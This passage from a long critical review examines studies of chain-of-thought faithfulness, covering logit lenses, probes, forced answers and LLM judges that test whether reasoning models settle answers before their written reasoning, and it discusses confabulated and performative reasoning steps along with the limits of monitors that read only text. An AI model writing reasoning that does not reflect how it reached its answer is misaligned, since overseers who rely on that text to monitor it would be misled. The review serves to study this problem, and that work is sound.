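Agreement averaged 61.9% across nine models and seven benchmarks, and varied much more between benchmarks than between models. On PrOntoQA, a set of symbolic logic problems, Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.914. On ProsQA, where models have to find a path through a network of invented categories, no model scored above 0.365, and Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.044.

The average is less reliable than it looks. To check whether the threshold matters, Li and colleagues recomputed agreement with thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5, leaving out Gemma 3 27B because of its compressed probabilities. The average for the other eight models stayed at about 0.556, so the choice of threshold evidently makes little difference. But their main results for the same eight models average 0.627, and something else about the calculation evidently accounts for the seven-point difference.

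The results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, are also odd. Four models scored about 0.9, and the other five scored between 0.13 and 0.25. Qwen2.5 scored 0.895 with 7 billion parameters, 0.193 with 14 billion and 0.897 with 32 billion. It is hard to see why the timing of a model's reasoning would change so sharply at 14 billion parameters and change back at 32 billion. Differences in how the models write or format their answers could easily produce these gaps, because both the lens and the text search depend on the exact form of the answer.

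### Whether confabulated steps follow a commitment

Confabulated steps made up 58.0% of the 168,302 mismatch events the detectors recorded. Hidden reasoning accounted for 19.9%, contradictory states for 15.5%, silent error correction for 5.2% and premature convergence for 1.4%. This ranking partly reflects how events are counted, since premature convergence can occur only once in a trace, while a confabulated step can occur dozens of times.

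Li and colleagues describe the 58.0% as mismatches that occur after the model has already committed. The definition doesn't require a commitment, because the probability can be flat at 0.05 as well as at 0.81. Suppose a text states the answer at step 3 of 8 while the lens probability stays at 0.05 throughout. Steps 3 to 8 are all mismatches with no change in probability, so all six count as confabulated even though the lens never showed a commitment.

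An estimated 85.4% of confabulated steps came from traces without premature convergence. Li and colleagues take this to show that confabulation isn't just a by-product of early commitment. Most confabulated steps therefore don't fit the pattern in the invented trace, where the model settles on an answer early and the text states it several steps later. They must come mostly from traces where the text stated the correct answer first, stated it at about the same time, or never stated it.

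A closer look at 1,704 confabulated steps gave more support to the original reading. The correct answer's average probability on these steps was 0.851, so by the lens's measure, the model had already committed to an answer. Li and colleagues emphasize most that the committed answer never changed during these steps, which they take as a sign that the model wasn't checking anything. However, a step only counts as confabulated if the probability barely moves, so the answer could hardly have changed. The sample also covers less than 2% of the confabulated steps in the study.

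They then tested whether the confabulated steps contribute to the answer. In 2,088 traces where only the confabulated-step detector fired, they cut the reasoning at a confabulated step and made the model answer. Its accuracy was 7.8 points higher than after a cut at a random step, and 2.8 points higher than after a cut one or two steps away. But they chose the confabulated step in each trace where the lens gave the correct answer the highest probability. Cutting there should raise accuracy whatever the step contributes. The advantage over nearby cuts also disappeared on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, where answers take more computation.

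In a second test, instead of cutting a confabulated step, the researchers replaced its text with text from a confabulated step in another trace and left the rest in place. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, compared with about 2 points when they did the same to other steps. This is better evidence that confabulated steps contribute little to the answer. The difference is small because losing almost any single step had little effect on the models' accuracy.

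### The correct answer and the model's own answer

The text search and the lens both look only for the correct answer. If a model reaches a wrong answer in its first step but doesn't write it until its last, neither method finds anything. Every step therefore counts as a match, and agreement is a perfect 1.0 despite the delay.

This probably inflates some of the real scores. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.779 for agreement on GPQA-Diamond, but in another of the paper's experiments it got none of 40 questions from that benchmark right. Much of the agreement may come from answers that appeared in neither the lens nor the text. The effect can't explain most of the agreement in every case, because Li and colleagues found higher agreement on correctly answered questions in the two models where they report the comparison.

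Zhang and colleagues track the model's eventual answer instead, so they could detect such cases. In their task of comparing two sums, Qwen3-4B got ten of 64 problems wrong. In eight of those ten, its preference for the wrong verdict settled an average of 18.6 tokens before it wrote that verdict.

In a small study, *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The car has to be there, so the right answer is to drive, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses. Jo then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states, to read the answer just before the model wrote it. The oracle read "walk" in 15 of 22 responses, compared with 4 of 23 readings on unrelated text. A lens that tracked the correct answer would track "drive" here, even though the model usually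 answered "walk".

It is less clear whether the oracle had found a commitment. It read "walk" in 10 of the 16 responses that recommended walking, and in five of the six that recommended driving. Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that long deliberation sometimes overrides it late. With so few cases, the oracle may just as well have picked up something about a short trip that is largely unrelated to the model's decision. Its readings also depended on how Jo phrased the question. On text that included the recommendation to walk, it got 11 of 16 right when asked to choose between walking and driving, but only 2 of 16 when asked what answer the model would give.

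### What the text search finds

Detect-Classify-Compare gets its text label by searching for the correct answer's string. The search doesn't distinguish a conclusion from a passing mention, and after the first match, the answer counts as stated for the rest of the trace.

The Cauchy–Schwarz proof by Qwen2.5-14B shows the difficulty. A search for "16" would succeed at the step where the model wrote that the expression is at least 16, one step before the lens detected the answer. By Li and colleagues' own definition of the text label, the answer therefore appeared in the text first, but they present the trace as hidden reasoning, in which the internal answer jumps and the text shows no change.

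In a multiple-choice question, a trace that begins by restating the options may name the correct one immediately. This could explain the negative timing gap on MMLU-Pro, where the answer usually appeared in the text before the lens detected it. Boppana and colleagues found the opposite order on MMLU-Redux. The two studies used different models and questions, but they differed even more in how they read the text. A string search counts an option that the model merely mentions, which Boppana's monitor must ignore.

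### Reasoning training and the usefulness of the text

DeepSeek made its distilled models by training existing models on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Several started from Qwen2.5, so Li and colleagues could compare models of the same size and architecture with and without this training. Average agreement hardly changed at 7 billion parameters (−0.005), rose at 14 billion (+0.056) and fell at 32 billion (−0.106). Most of the fall came from MMLU-Pro, where agreement dropped from 0.897 to 0.231. Without that benchmark, the average fell by 0.012.

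The mix of mismatches changed more. At 32 billion parameters, the share of confabulated steps fell from 57.6% to 37.4%, while the share of contradictory states rose from 7.1% to 28.9%. Li and colleagues warn that a monitor designed to catch one type could miss the other. However, the distilled model still produced almost as many confabulated steps as before (9,674, down from 10,096), while the number of contradictory states, which are confident mismatches, rose from 1,246 to 7,480.

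The paper's most worrying claim is that written reasoning may be least faithful where it is most useful, but the evidence for this depends on one benchmark, ProsQA. The researchers measured how much the accuracy of five models improved when they reasoned before answering. Across 35 combinations of model and benchmark, larger improvements went with lower agreement, with a correlation of −0.42. Without ProsQA, the correlation was +0.09, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

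Li and colleagues defend ProsQA as the clearest case of the trade-off. Models almost never solve its problems without written reasoning and solve over 94% with it, yet the lens detects the answer well before it appears in the text. Li and colleagues also note that the correlation was negative within each of the five models. But each correlation has only seven points, one of which is ProsQA. ProsQA is also the benchmark with invented words for answers, so the lens may be scoring fragments that several candidates share. Given that doubt, ProsQA can't support a general link between usefulness and faithfulness on its own.

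### Knowing that a problem is unsolvable

Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, look for both sides of the mismatch in the hidden states, whereas the comparisons so far set hidden states against text. They use 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 variants made unsolvable by removing necessary information or adding a contradiction. In one variant, the task is to find the number of licence plates with two different letters, but an added condition requires the two letters to be the same. Llama 3.1 8B gave the answer 1,170 despite the contradiction.

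The researchers train two linear probes on hidden states from each model's responses. The knowledge probe predicts whether the problem is actually unsolvable. The verbalisation probe predicts whether an LLM judge, Llama 3.3 70B, would find that the model's written response treats the problem as unsolvable. On the licence-plate problem, the knowledge probe predicted "unsolvable" and the verbalisation probe predicted "solved".

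Two of the researchers labelled 100 traces, and the judge agreed with each of them almost as closely as they agreed with each other (Cohen's kappa of 0.94 and 0.96, respectively). It is less clear what the labels mean, because the paper defines them by the dominant behaviour throughout the trace, while the judge's prompt defines them by the model's final position. A trace with forty lines of calculation followed by a statement that a number is missing would get a different label under each definition.

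Across seven models, the knowledge probe's AUROC ranged from 0.655 to 0.872 and the verbalisation probe's from 0.831 to 0.937. The two probes learned directions with a cosine similarity between 0.26 and 0.65, where 1 means identical directions. Xiros and colleagues conclude that models represent knowledge and verbalisation separately, and that when a model invents a solution, its verbalisation has changed more than its knowledge.

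The way they labelled the data makes the second conclusion hard to avoid. They compare responses that admit an unsolvable problem has no solution with responses that invent one. The verbalisation probe was trained to separate these two groups, while the knowledge probe was trained to give them the same label, because all the problems are unsolvable. The verbalisation probe would therefore show the larger difference between the groups even if the model had no stable knowledge of whether a problem is solvable.

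The same applies to the experiments with prompts. When the prompt warned that the problem was very likely unsolvable, only the verbalisation probe's prediction changed for 55.2% of Gemma 4 31B's readings, and only the knowledge probe's changed for 8.4%. The warning changed what the model wrote, which is what the verbalisation probe tracks. The knowledge probe's label for each problem was the same under every prompt, so its training favoured predictions that didn't change with the warning.

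"Knowledge" also overstates what the first probe was trained to predict, which is a fact about the dataset. The probe could succeed by detecting traces of the edits that made problems unsolvable, even if the model had concluded nothing from them. The prompts may also have helped the probe. In the most explicit prompt, the researchers told the model why the problem was probably unsolvable, and they used this prompt only with unsolvable problems. They pooled the prompts for training, and unsolvable problems made up 81% of the probe's training data but 78% of the benchmark, which suggests that the pool included this prompt. If so, the probe could get those examples right just by recognising the prompt.

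The probes' accuracy over the course of a trace is more informative. In the distilled 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the knowledge probe, which predicts whether the problem can be solved, did better than chance from the earliest part of the thinking and improved little after that. The verbalisation probe, which predicts the model's eventual verdict, started lower, overtook the knowledge probe partway through and did best in the final response. If the model had settled its verdict at the start and spent the rest of the trace justifying it, the verbalisation probe should have done well from the start.

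## What a readable answer does not prove

Suppose a probe predicts the answer D at token 50 of a 500-token trace on the planet question, and the model's final answer is also D. The probe's accuracy supports the claim that the hidden states at token 50 contain enough information to predict D. It does not support the claims that the model itself favours D at that point or that nothing it writes afterwards could change the answer. Both would also have to be true before we could conclude that the model had decided by token 50 and that the other 450 tokens played no part in producing the answer.

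Even that step can mislead, because a probe may succeed for reasons that have little to do with a decision by the model. The model may just be about to write "D" as it goes through the options. The wording of the question may reveal the answer. The probe may be powerful enough to compute the answer itself from facts in the hidden states. A probe that predicts whether the answer will be right may have learned only which questions are easy.

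### The next name or the final answer

When a model weighs several candidates, it writes their names, and just before each name, its hidden state must contain the information needed to produce it. An answer probe could therefore be detecting the next name rather than the final answer. Han and colleagues tested this by applying their two probes, one for the next name and one for the final answer, to tokens where the next name was certain to be wrong.

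DecisionDepth is a set of synthetic logic puzzles that each list every candidate once, in the same role and in random order, so no surface feature identifies the answer. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of them with written reasoning. Both probes used the 353 correct traces in which a wrong candidate's name came first.

The two probes have different chance levels. With K candidates, a random guess at the final answer is right 1/K of the time. The next name is always a wrong candidate here, so a probe that had only learned to exclude the right answer would already score 1/(K−1). The emission gap subtracts each chance level before comparing the probes:

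$$\Delta_{\text{emit}}=\big[\mathrm{Acc}(M)-\mathbb{E}[1/(K-1)]\big]-\big[\mathrm{Acc}(F)-\mathbb{E}[1/K]\big]$$

Here $M$ is the next candidate named, $F$ is the final answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over puzzles. In Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy was 96.6% for the next name (chance 23.4%) and 22.1% for the final answer (chance 18.6%), which gives an emission gap of 0.696. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 0.575. A gap at the last layer alone would be unsurprising, because that layer has to determine the next token, but in Qwen3.5-4B the same pattern appeared from layer 20 of 32 onwards.

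A probe can therefore identify a candidate almost perfectly from a hidden state even when the model isn't going to choose that candidate. This doesn't show that earlier studies mistook upcoming words for decisions. The final-answer probe found almost nothing at these tokens, as expected if the model hadn't yet solved the puzzle. It is hard to tell whether a probe is detecting the upcoming word or the decision only when the next name is also the final answer. Han and colleagues say nobody has tested whether upcoming words explain the success of answer probes elsewhere.

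### The opposite result on MMLU

Han and colleagues repeated the comparison in a setting closer to that of Boppana and colleagues. Qwen3-8B reasoned through multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and attention probes read the whole prefix. They used every position where the model would refer, within the next 64 tokens, to an option other than its final answer. At layer 22, the probe for the next option beat its baseline, which always guessed the most common letter, by 23.0 percentage points, and the probe for the final answer beat its own baseline by 62.8 points.

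This final-answer probe doesn't seem to have relied on upcoming or recent words. It was 40.2 points above its baseline before the model had referred to any option, while copying the most recently mentioned letter gave a lead of only 17.5 points. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time.

The size of the difference between the two probes means less than its direction. The final answer stays the same throughout a trace while the next option keeps changing, so the final answer is easier to predict with a probe that pools over the whole prefix. Even a predictor given the best single letter to guess for each question would be right about the next option only 57.7% of the time.

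Han and colleagues can't say why the order reversed, because they had changed the model, the task, the token positions and the probe all at once. They tried to separate some of these factors by testing two models on both tasks under one protocol. On DecisionDepth, the probes for the next name didn't train reliably. For Qwen3.5-4B, only 2 of 12 reduced their training loss, so they report no comparison for that task.

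The MMLU half produced a result for Qwen3.5-4B, though the researchers call it exploratory. At layer 19, the final-answer probe had the larger lead, by 35.6 points. The same model therefore gave opposite results on the two tasks, so a difference between models can't fully explain the reversal. The task may matter more, because a model can recall the answers to many MMLU questions as soon as it reads them but has to work through a DecisionDepth puzzle. The change of probe could also account for part of the reversal.

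### Easy questions and long traces

Many studies train probes to predict whether a model's answer will be right, but a probe can do this well just by recognising easy questions. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) trained probes on a model's attempts at 1,500 mathematics problems, half easy and half hard. After four tokens of reasoning, the probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.84. David concludes that the model's assessment of its own success emerges after only a few tokens.

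Four tokens hold little more than an opening phrase, so almost all of this information must come from the question. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. At those rates, a rule based only on which half a problem came from would have an AUROC of about 0.77. The probe had learned more than this, since it scored 0.77 within the easy half and 0.72 within the hard half, but difficulty also varies within each half. David compared the probe with the model's next-token uncertainty and the length of the text, which together reached at most 0.59, but neither is a good measure of how hard a question is.

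The traces also had a limit of 512 tokens, and 566 of them reached it before finishing. If unfinished traces counted as wrong, the probe could have done well by predicting which solutions would be long.

Long traces cause another problem when researchers plot a probe's accuracy against token position. Easy questions finish early and drop out, so the later points come mostly from hard ones. David's curve falls for this reason, while accuracy within each half stays nearly constant. The fall is therefore not evidence that the model grows more doubtful. Boppana and colleagues largely avoid the problem by measuring position as a share of the trace.

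He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, removed differences between questions altogether. They sampled 32 traces for each question and tested whether a probe ranked correct traces above incorrect ones for the same question. The probe read hidden states about 15% of the way through. These are its average AUROCs over four models:

| Benchmark | Across questions | Within a question |
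|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| BBH (logical deduction) | 0.72 | 0.52 |

Most of the probe's success came from telling questions apart. The main exception was a distilled DeepSeek model on GSM8K, where the score fell only from 0.63 to 0.62.

He and colleagues also compared a correctness probe with forced answers in two models on GSM8K. The probe did well very early in the trace, when almost none of the 128 forced answers per trace were right. The hidden states showed that the model was likely to solve the problem, but it couldn't yet give the solution.

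The scores within questions may also be low because some outcomes are still open 15% of the way through a trace. He and colleagues sampled tokens at random, so two traces that are alike at that point can diverge later, and no probe could predict how each will end.

The paper's own method, phase alignment, trains probes on pairs of correct and incorrect traces for the same question. It matches the traces by relative progress because the second step may set up the problem in one trace and do the main calculation in another. At the final phase, the probes reached within-question AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.94. By then the answer may already follow from the text, so the result has little bearing on whether the model settled on an answer early. A simpler probe that used the tokens just before the answer often scored nearly as well, and for Llama 3.1 8B on MATH-500 it scored higher, at 0.83 against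 0.77.

Even two traces for the same question can differ in ways that help a probe tell them apart. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.740 for hidden states on pairs of correct and incorrect answers to the same question. In a second set of pairs, the correct response stated its final answer later than the incorrect one 78% of the time. A probe could separate many of those pairs by learning how close a response is to its end. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* tries to avoid this kind of position bias with its window of recent sentences.

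Question difficulty can't explain why a probe succeeds at predicting the answer itself, because you can't tell whether the answer is B or C just from knowing that the question is easy. But difficulty does affect how to interpret that success, since an early guess is most likely to match the final answer when the question is easy.

### Baselines, control tasks and planted signals

A text-only baseline is a classifier that predicts the same label as the probe without using hidden states. If the two do equally well, the probe's performance is no evidence that it uses anything beyond the text. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) uses a baseline built from eleven features of the trace, such as how often it backtracks and where the final answer appears. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the baseline predicted correctness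 with an AUROC of 0.77 and the probe with 0.81. The probe's lead of about 0.04 was below the 0.05 minimum that the researchers had set in advance for counting a lead as evidence that the probe was using hidden information.

They also tried to locate the step after which a failing trace could no longer be rescued. No single probe did better than a rule that guessed a late step from the length of the trace alone.

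Changing a probe's training labels and design can reverse which kind of trace it tends to score higher. Subhnil and colleagues compared traces that one step had made unrecoverable with wrong traces that the model could still have rescued. A probe trained on final correctness scored the unrecoverable trace higher in 76% of pairs. Another probe, trained partly on how often continuations succeed, did so in 40%, although both read hidden states from the same layers. It is hard to tell from these scores which traces the model itself represented as going well.

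In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) looked for early decisions in Qwen3-8B, which had to decide whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. Before the model began reasoning, a probe predicted its decision with an AUROC of 0.664, while a text baseline, which used only the words of the conversation, reached 0.631. The probe's score stayed near its initial level for the first three quarters of the reasoning and rose to 0.976 at the end.

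A probe on a version of the model fine-tuned to decide without reasoning reached 0.997 at the same position in the prompt, against a text baseline of 0.621. This makes the reasoning model's low score more convincing, because it shows that a probe can find an early decision when there is one.

The late score of 0.976 is harder to interpret. By then the model had written its reasoning, but the text baseline used only the conversation. A fair baseline would also use the reasoning, which may already make the decision obvious.

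A text baseline can also miss things a better reader would notice. Mendi and Bent's classifier counted words and gave more weight to rare ones, so it couldn't use word order or background knowledge. A probe that beats this classifier has detected more than vocabulary, but a capable reader might still have predicted the decision from the conversation.

A probe can predict labels correctly by detecting where each example came from. In the data, conversations that called for the assistant to speak came from constructed scenarios, while many of the others were ordinary background dialogue. Mendi and Bent therefore compared examples within one type of scenario.

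Control tasks test whether a probe succeeds because of its own capacity. In Hewitt and Liang's 2019 version, researchers give each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, then train the probe to predict those labels, which it can do only by memorising them. If the probe does about as well on the random labels as on the real ones, its success on the real task is weak evidence about the hidden states.

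Han and colleagues tested whether a larger probe could solve the puzzles itself. They trained four probes of increasing size on hidden states from before the reasoning began. Accuracy on the training puzzles rose from 30.0% for the smallest probe to 95.9% for the largest, which had 6.3 million parameters. Accuracy on new puzzles stayed between 15.7% and 19.3%, around chance, so the largest probe could memorise answers but not solve the puzzles.

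Another check is to train a probe on shuffled labels, which should do no better than chance. Han and colleagues expected a score of about a third, but in a distilled DeepSeek model, the probe for the next option still scored 42.6% after shuffling. Models tend to discuss options in order, so some letters are more likely to come next than others. The researchers therefore didn't count that experiment as support for their main result.

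Planted signals guard against the opposite mistake of concluding from a failed probe that the information is absent. Han and colleagues added a vector for the correct answer to each hidden state and retrained the probe. It found the answer 97.5% of the time with the vector at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth, 24.9% at a thirtieth and 22.1% with no planted signal. The probe could therefore detect a fairly weak signal of this kind, although the model may encode the answer in a form the planted vector doesn't resemble. On logic problems from BBH, the probe missed the signal at a tenth of full strength, so its failure to find the answer there is weaker evidence that the answer is absent.

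### Information the model may not be using

A probe can pass all of these tests and still find information that doesn't influence the answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studied this with addition, where the intermediate values are known. Its probes predicted carries, the 1s that pass from one column to the next, in Olmo 3 7B at different stages of training.

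Carries were about equally readable early and late in training, but much harder to read during the reasoning than at the end of the prompt. At the end of the prompt, probes for the carry into a column had an average accuracy of 71.1% at the earlier stage of training and 73.8% at the later one, compared with 57.3% for always guessing the more common value. Two thirds of the way through the reasoning, their accuracy was 57.2% and 60.8%.

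Forced answers showed a different pattern. On 100 problems with two or four digits, the models were right 98–99% of the time with no reasoning, 17–22% when Dalton stopped their reasoning two thirds of the way through, and 89–96% after the complete reasoning. On 77 longer problems, Dalton defined commitment as the point after which every forced answer was right. Whichever model wrote the reasoning and whichever model answered, at most 18.8% of traces had reached that point halfway through, and at most 44.4% had reached it 80% of the way through.

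Dalton concludes that being able to decode information doesn't mean the model has committed to an answer. This is surely right, but the evidence is less direct than it sounds. The probes decoded carries, which are intermediate values used to compute the answer. Probes for the answer's digits did no better than always guessing the most common digit. The study therefore has no case where a probe found the answer early and the model ranked a different one higher.

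Forced answering may also make a model seem to commit to its answer later than it does. The models could add almost perfectly before they started reasoning, and they presumably still could two thirds of the way through. Dalton suggests that an unfinished calculation may steer the output towards intermediate results. Probes can have the opposite problem, making commitment seem earlier than it is.

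Ye, Loffgren and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compared probes with a measure of how much the answer depends on the text. They corrupted one reasoning step, deleted everything after it, and measured the model's margin, which is how far the score of the correct answer's token exceeds that of the next best token. Their metric, normalized logit difference decay or NLDD, is the percentage of the margin that this removes:

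$$\mathrm{NLDD}=\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupt}}}{|\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}}|}\times100$$

LD is the margin divided by the typical spread of the model's output scores. An NLDD of 100 means that the corruption removed the whole margin, and a negative value means that the margin grew. On the logic problems of PrOntoQA, the probes predicted whether the final answer was true or false:

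| Model | Probe accuracy | NLDD | Answers right before and after corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 91.7% | 84.3 | 100% and 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.8% | 20.6 | 100% and 92% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91.7% | −52.5 | 99% and 78% |

The probes did equally well in all three models, and the geometry of the hidden states was also similar. Ye and colleagues measured how well the pattern of similarities between examples survived corruption, and the correlations were all between 0.18 and 0.25. But corruption had very different effects on the three models, and neither the probes nor the geometry would have shown which model depended most on its text.

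Ye and colleagues call Gemma's behaviour "anti-faithful" because its average margin grew. But corruption lowered Gemma's accuracy by 21 percentage points, compared with 8 for Llama, so by that measure Gemma depended more on its reasoning. The nearly identical probe scores are suspicious because, if about 92% of the labels were the same, a probe that always predicted the more common label would get this score in any model.

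In another task, Gemma had to give the next bracket in a sequence. It got every problem wrong, although a probe recovered the number of open brackets with 82% accuracy. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model had the right information but couldn't turn it into an answer. However, each reasoning step ends by stating the number of open brackets, and the probe reads the hidden state at that point, so the probe may only have recovered a number already in the text.

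### When probes and forced answers agree

The objections are weaker when a probe and a forced answer both predict the final answer early, as Boppana and colleagues found on MMLU-Redux. Unlike a probe, a forced answer shows what the model would say if stopped at that point.

The other explanations also fit this case poorly. The model usually isn't about to name an option at the start of its reasoning, and a question's difficulty doesn't reveal which letter the model will choose. For questions that mostly need recall, the agreement therefore removes most of the reasons to doubt the second step, which is that the model already favours the answer.

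Being able to read a model's final answer early in its reasoning is weak evidence that the rest of the text couldn't have changed it. Suppose a model's quick guesses are right on 90% of easy questions, and its careful reasoning, starting afresh each time, is also right on 90%. The two will match on at least 80% of questions even if the guess has no influence on the reasoning. So on easy questions we should expect the early guess to match the final answer, whether the reasoning really checks the guess or only appears to.

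Wrong answers make a better test, because a guess and a fresh calculation are less likely to produce the same mistake. In the MMLU experiment by Han and colleagues, the probe usually predicted the model's wrong answers, which suggests that it tracked something specific to the model's eventual choice. But that result averages over all positions in the reasoning, including those near the end. A stronger test would take questions that the model answers differently from run to run and check whether the probe can predict each run's answer from early positions alone.

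The objections still apply in full where the two methods don't agree early. On GPQA-Diamond, both methods started near chance, and in the GSM8K experiment by He and colleagues, early forced answers were almost always wrong even though the correctness probe did well. Difficulty alone doesn't determine whether the methods agree early. On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-OSS-120B's performativity rate was 0.227 with the probe and 0.185 with forced answers, far above DeepSeek-R1's.

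## When judges and probes disagree

A reading from hidden states can mislead, and an LLM judge has only the text to go on, so if they disagree about a trace, either could be wrong. Li and colleagues built Detect-Classify-Compare, a framework that sorts mismatches between a logit lens and the written reasoning into five types. When they checked its labels against three LLM judges, the judges mostly agreed with one another but rarely with the framework.

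### Three judges and 300 traces

The judges were Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Li and colleagues describe them as coming from different model families, although two are Qwen models. Each judge assigned one of the five mismatch types to each of 300 traces. Pairs of judges agreed on the type for 77–82% of traces, and all three agreed for 71%. The majority vote matched the type that the researchers' own detectors had assigned for only 24% of traces.

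The judges labeled 82.0% of their cases as premature convergence, meaning the model settled on the answer at least two steps before stating it. Confabulated steps, hidden reasoning and contradictory states each made up about 6% of their labels, and silent error correction made up 0.3%. In contrast, the detectors classed 58.0% of mismatches across the whole study as confabulated steps and 1.4% as premature convergence.

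According to the paper's main text, the judges saw only the written reasoning, but according to the appendix, they also saw "summary signals" from the detection pipeline. The paper never describes these signals. Premature convergence depends on the step at which the lens first detects the answer, which isn't visible in the written reasoning. If the signals included that step, the judges could have chosen their labels without reading the reasoning, but if not, they had to guess when the model had settled on its answer.

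### Why the same labels score 0.78 and 0.36

Li and colleagues report two measures of how well the judges agreed with one another. Gwet's AC1 was 0.78, which looks high, while Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more labellers, was 0.36. Both use the same formula as Cohen's kappa, with observed agreement now meaning the share of pairs of labels for the same trace that match. They differ only in how they estimate $p_e$, the agreement expected by chance. If $\pi_k$ is the share of all labels that went to type $k$, and there are $q$ types, then

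$$p_e^{\text{Fleiss}}=\sum_k \pi_k^2,\qquad p_e^{\text{AC1}}=\frac{1}{q-1}\sum_k \pi_k(1-\pi_k)$$

Fleiss' version imagines judges who ignore the trace and hand out labels at their overall rates. Two judges who each choose premature convergence 82% of the time would both choose it for 67% of traces without reading anything. The other types add a little more:

$$p_e^{\text{Fleiss}}\approx 0.820^2+3\times0.059^2+0.003^2\approx0.683$$

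$$p_e^{\text{AC1}}\approx\frac{1-0.683}{4}\approx0.079$$

The published scores both imply an observed agreement of about 0.798, which gives

$$\kappa\approx\frac{0.798-0.683}{1-0.683}\approx0.36,\qquad \text{AC1}\approx\frac{0.798-0.079}{1-0.079}\approx0.78$$

The choice between kappa and AC1 depends on what counts as chance agreement. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, introduced AC1 for data in which one label is very common. In one example, two raters decide whether each of 125 people has a trait. They both say yes for 118 people and disagree about the other seven. They agree 94.4% of the time, yet Fleiss' kappa is slightly below zero. Gwet finds this absurd and argues that kappa treats every label as a possible guess, when raters probably guess only some of the time.

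AC1 uses how evenly the labels are spread to estimate how often raters guess. If nearly all the labels are the same, the estimate is low. AC1 also assumes that guesses fall evenly across the labels and that any label that isn't a guess is correct. In the example, AC1 is 0.94. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, also favour AC1, based on three evaluators' ratings of 57 clinical trials.

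Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, object that AC1 adjusts for chance agreement in the wrong direction. With two possible labels, its chance term equals the probability that two independent raters *disagree*. As one label becomes more common, raters agree more often by chance, but AC1 subtracts less. In their example, two raters each say yes to 90% of cases and never both say no to the same case. The raters agree on 80% of cases, the lowest possible at those rates, and Cohen's kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76.

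Gwet also ran simulations in which kappa fell well below the true reliability, while AC1 came within about 2% of it. Vach and Gerke reply that this was to be expected, because Gwet used the same model of guessing to define true reliability in the simulation and to derive AC1.

Kappa seems more informative than AC1 for the three judges. If they had ignored the traces but used each label at the same overall rate, their AC1 would still have been about 0.66, so most of the 0.78 reflects a shared preference for the label "premature convergence". The published totals also imply that when one judge chose another type, a second judge chose the same type at most 44% of the time. This is because about 20% of pairs of labels didn't match, and every such pair contains at least one label other than premature convergence, but only 18% of all labels were other types.

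AC1 assumes that confident labels are correct, which is an especially poor assumption for LLM judges. Three models with the same bias would agree without guessing, and all three could be wrong.

The same problem affects the human check in the study. Three people labelled 100 mismatches, with an AC1 of 0.71, which Li and colleagues call comparable to the judges' score. They don't report how often the three labellers chose each type. Kappa would also be 0.71 if the labels were evenly spread across the types, but about 0.16 if they were as lopsided as the judges' labels.

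### What a 24% match means

Li and colleagues don't correct the agreement between the judges' majority and the detectors for chance. They describe the 300 traces as "stratified" but don't explain how they divided them or how many had each detector label. If each of the five types had 60 traces, judges who ignored the traces would be expected to match the detectors on 60 of the 300 (20%), whatever types they preferred. The judges' majority matched on about 72, and a gap of that size could plausibly be luck.

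The votes were too lopsided for a high match rate, however good the judgement. If the majority votes had the same mix as the individual labels, at most 38% could have matched an even spread of detector labels.

How to interpret the 24% match rate depends on the mix of detector labels in the sample. If the labels followed the mix of mismatches in the whole study, of which 58.0% were confabulated steps, chance agreement would be only about 7%, and a 24% match rate would be poor but clearly better than chance. In any case, the detectors can't have labelled more than about 42% of the traces as premature convergence. Because 82% of the judges' votes were for that type, a larger share would have pushed the match rate above 24%. The judges must therefore have chosen premature convergence for many traces that the detectors had labelled as something else.

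Knowing what share of the traces the detectors labelled as premature convergence would settle much of this, but that number is missing. A rule that gave every trace that label would match the detectors at exactly that rate. If the share was about 24%, reading the traces added nothing to the judges' match rate.

### Whether fluent text fooled the judges

Li and colleagues treat the gap as a finding in itself. They argue that confabulated steps look like real deliberation, so a judge that only reads the text will miss them. Mittal and Arike provide some independent support for the idea that judges overlook what is missing from fluent text. They found that judges still gave high completeness scores to solutions that had lost most of their middle steps.

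But premature convergence is an odd label for a fooled judge to choose. The label means that the model already had its answer but kept writing as if it didn't, which is very close to what Li and colleagues mean by performative reasoning. A judge that took the text at face value would presumably call it faithful. The shares of the five mismatch types add up to about 100%, so the judges either had no option to call a trace faithful or never used it.

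The argument is also hard to test as they state it, because a study can't validate labels if both outcomes count as support. They ran the study to validate their labels, and a high match rate would presumably have counted in their favor. When the rate was low, they wrote that this was "not a failure of the taxonomy" but a demonstration of the problem it measures.

### One label per trace or one per step

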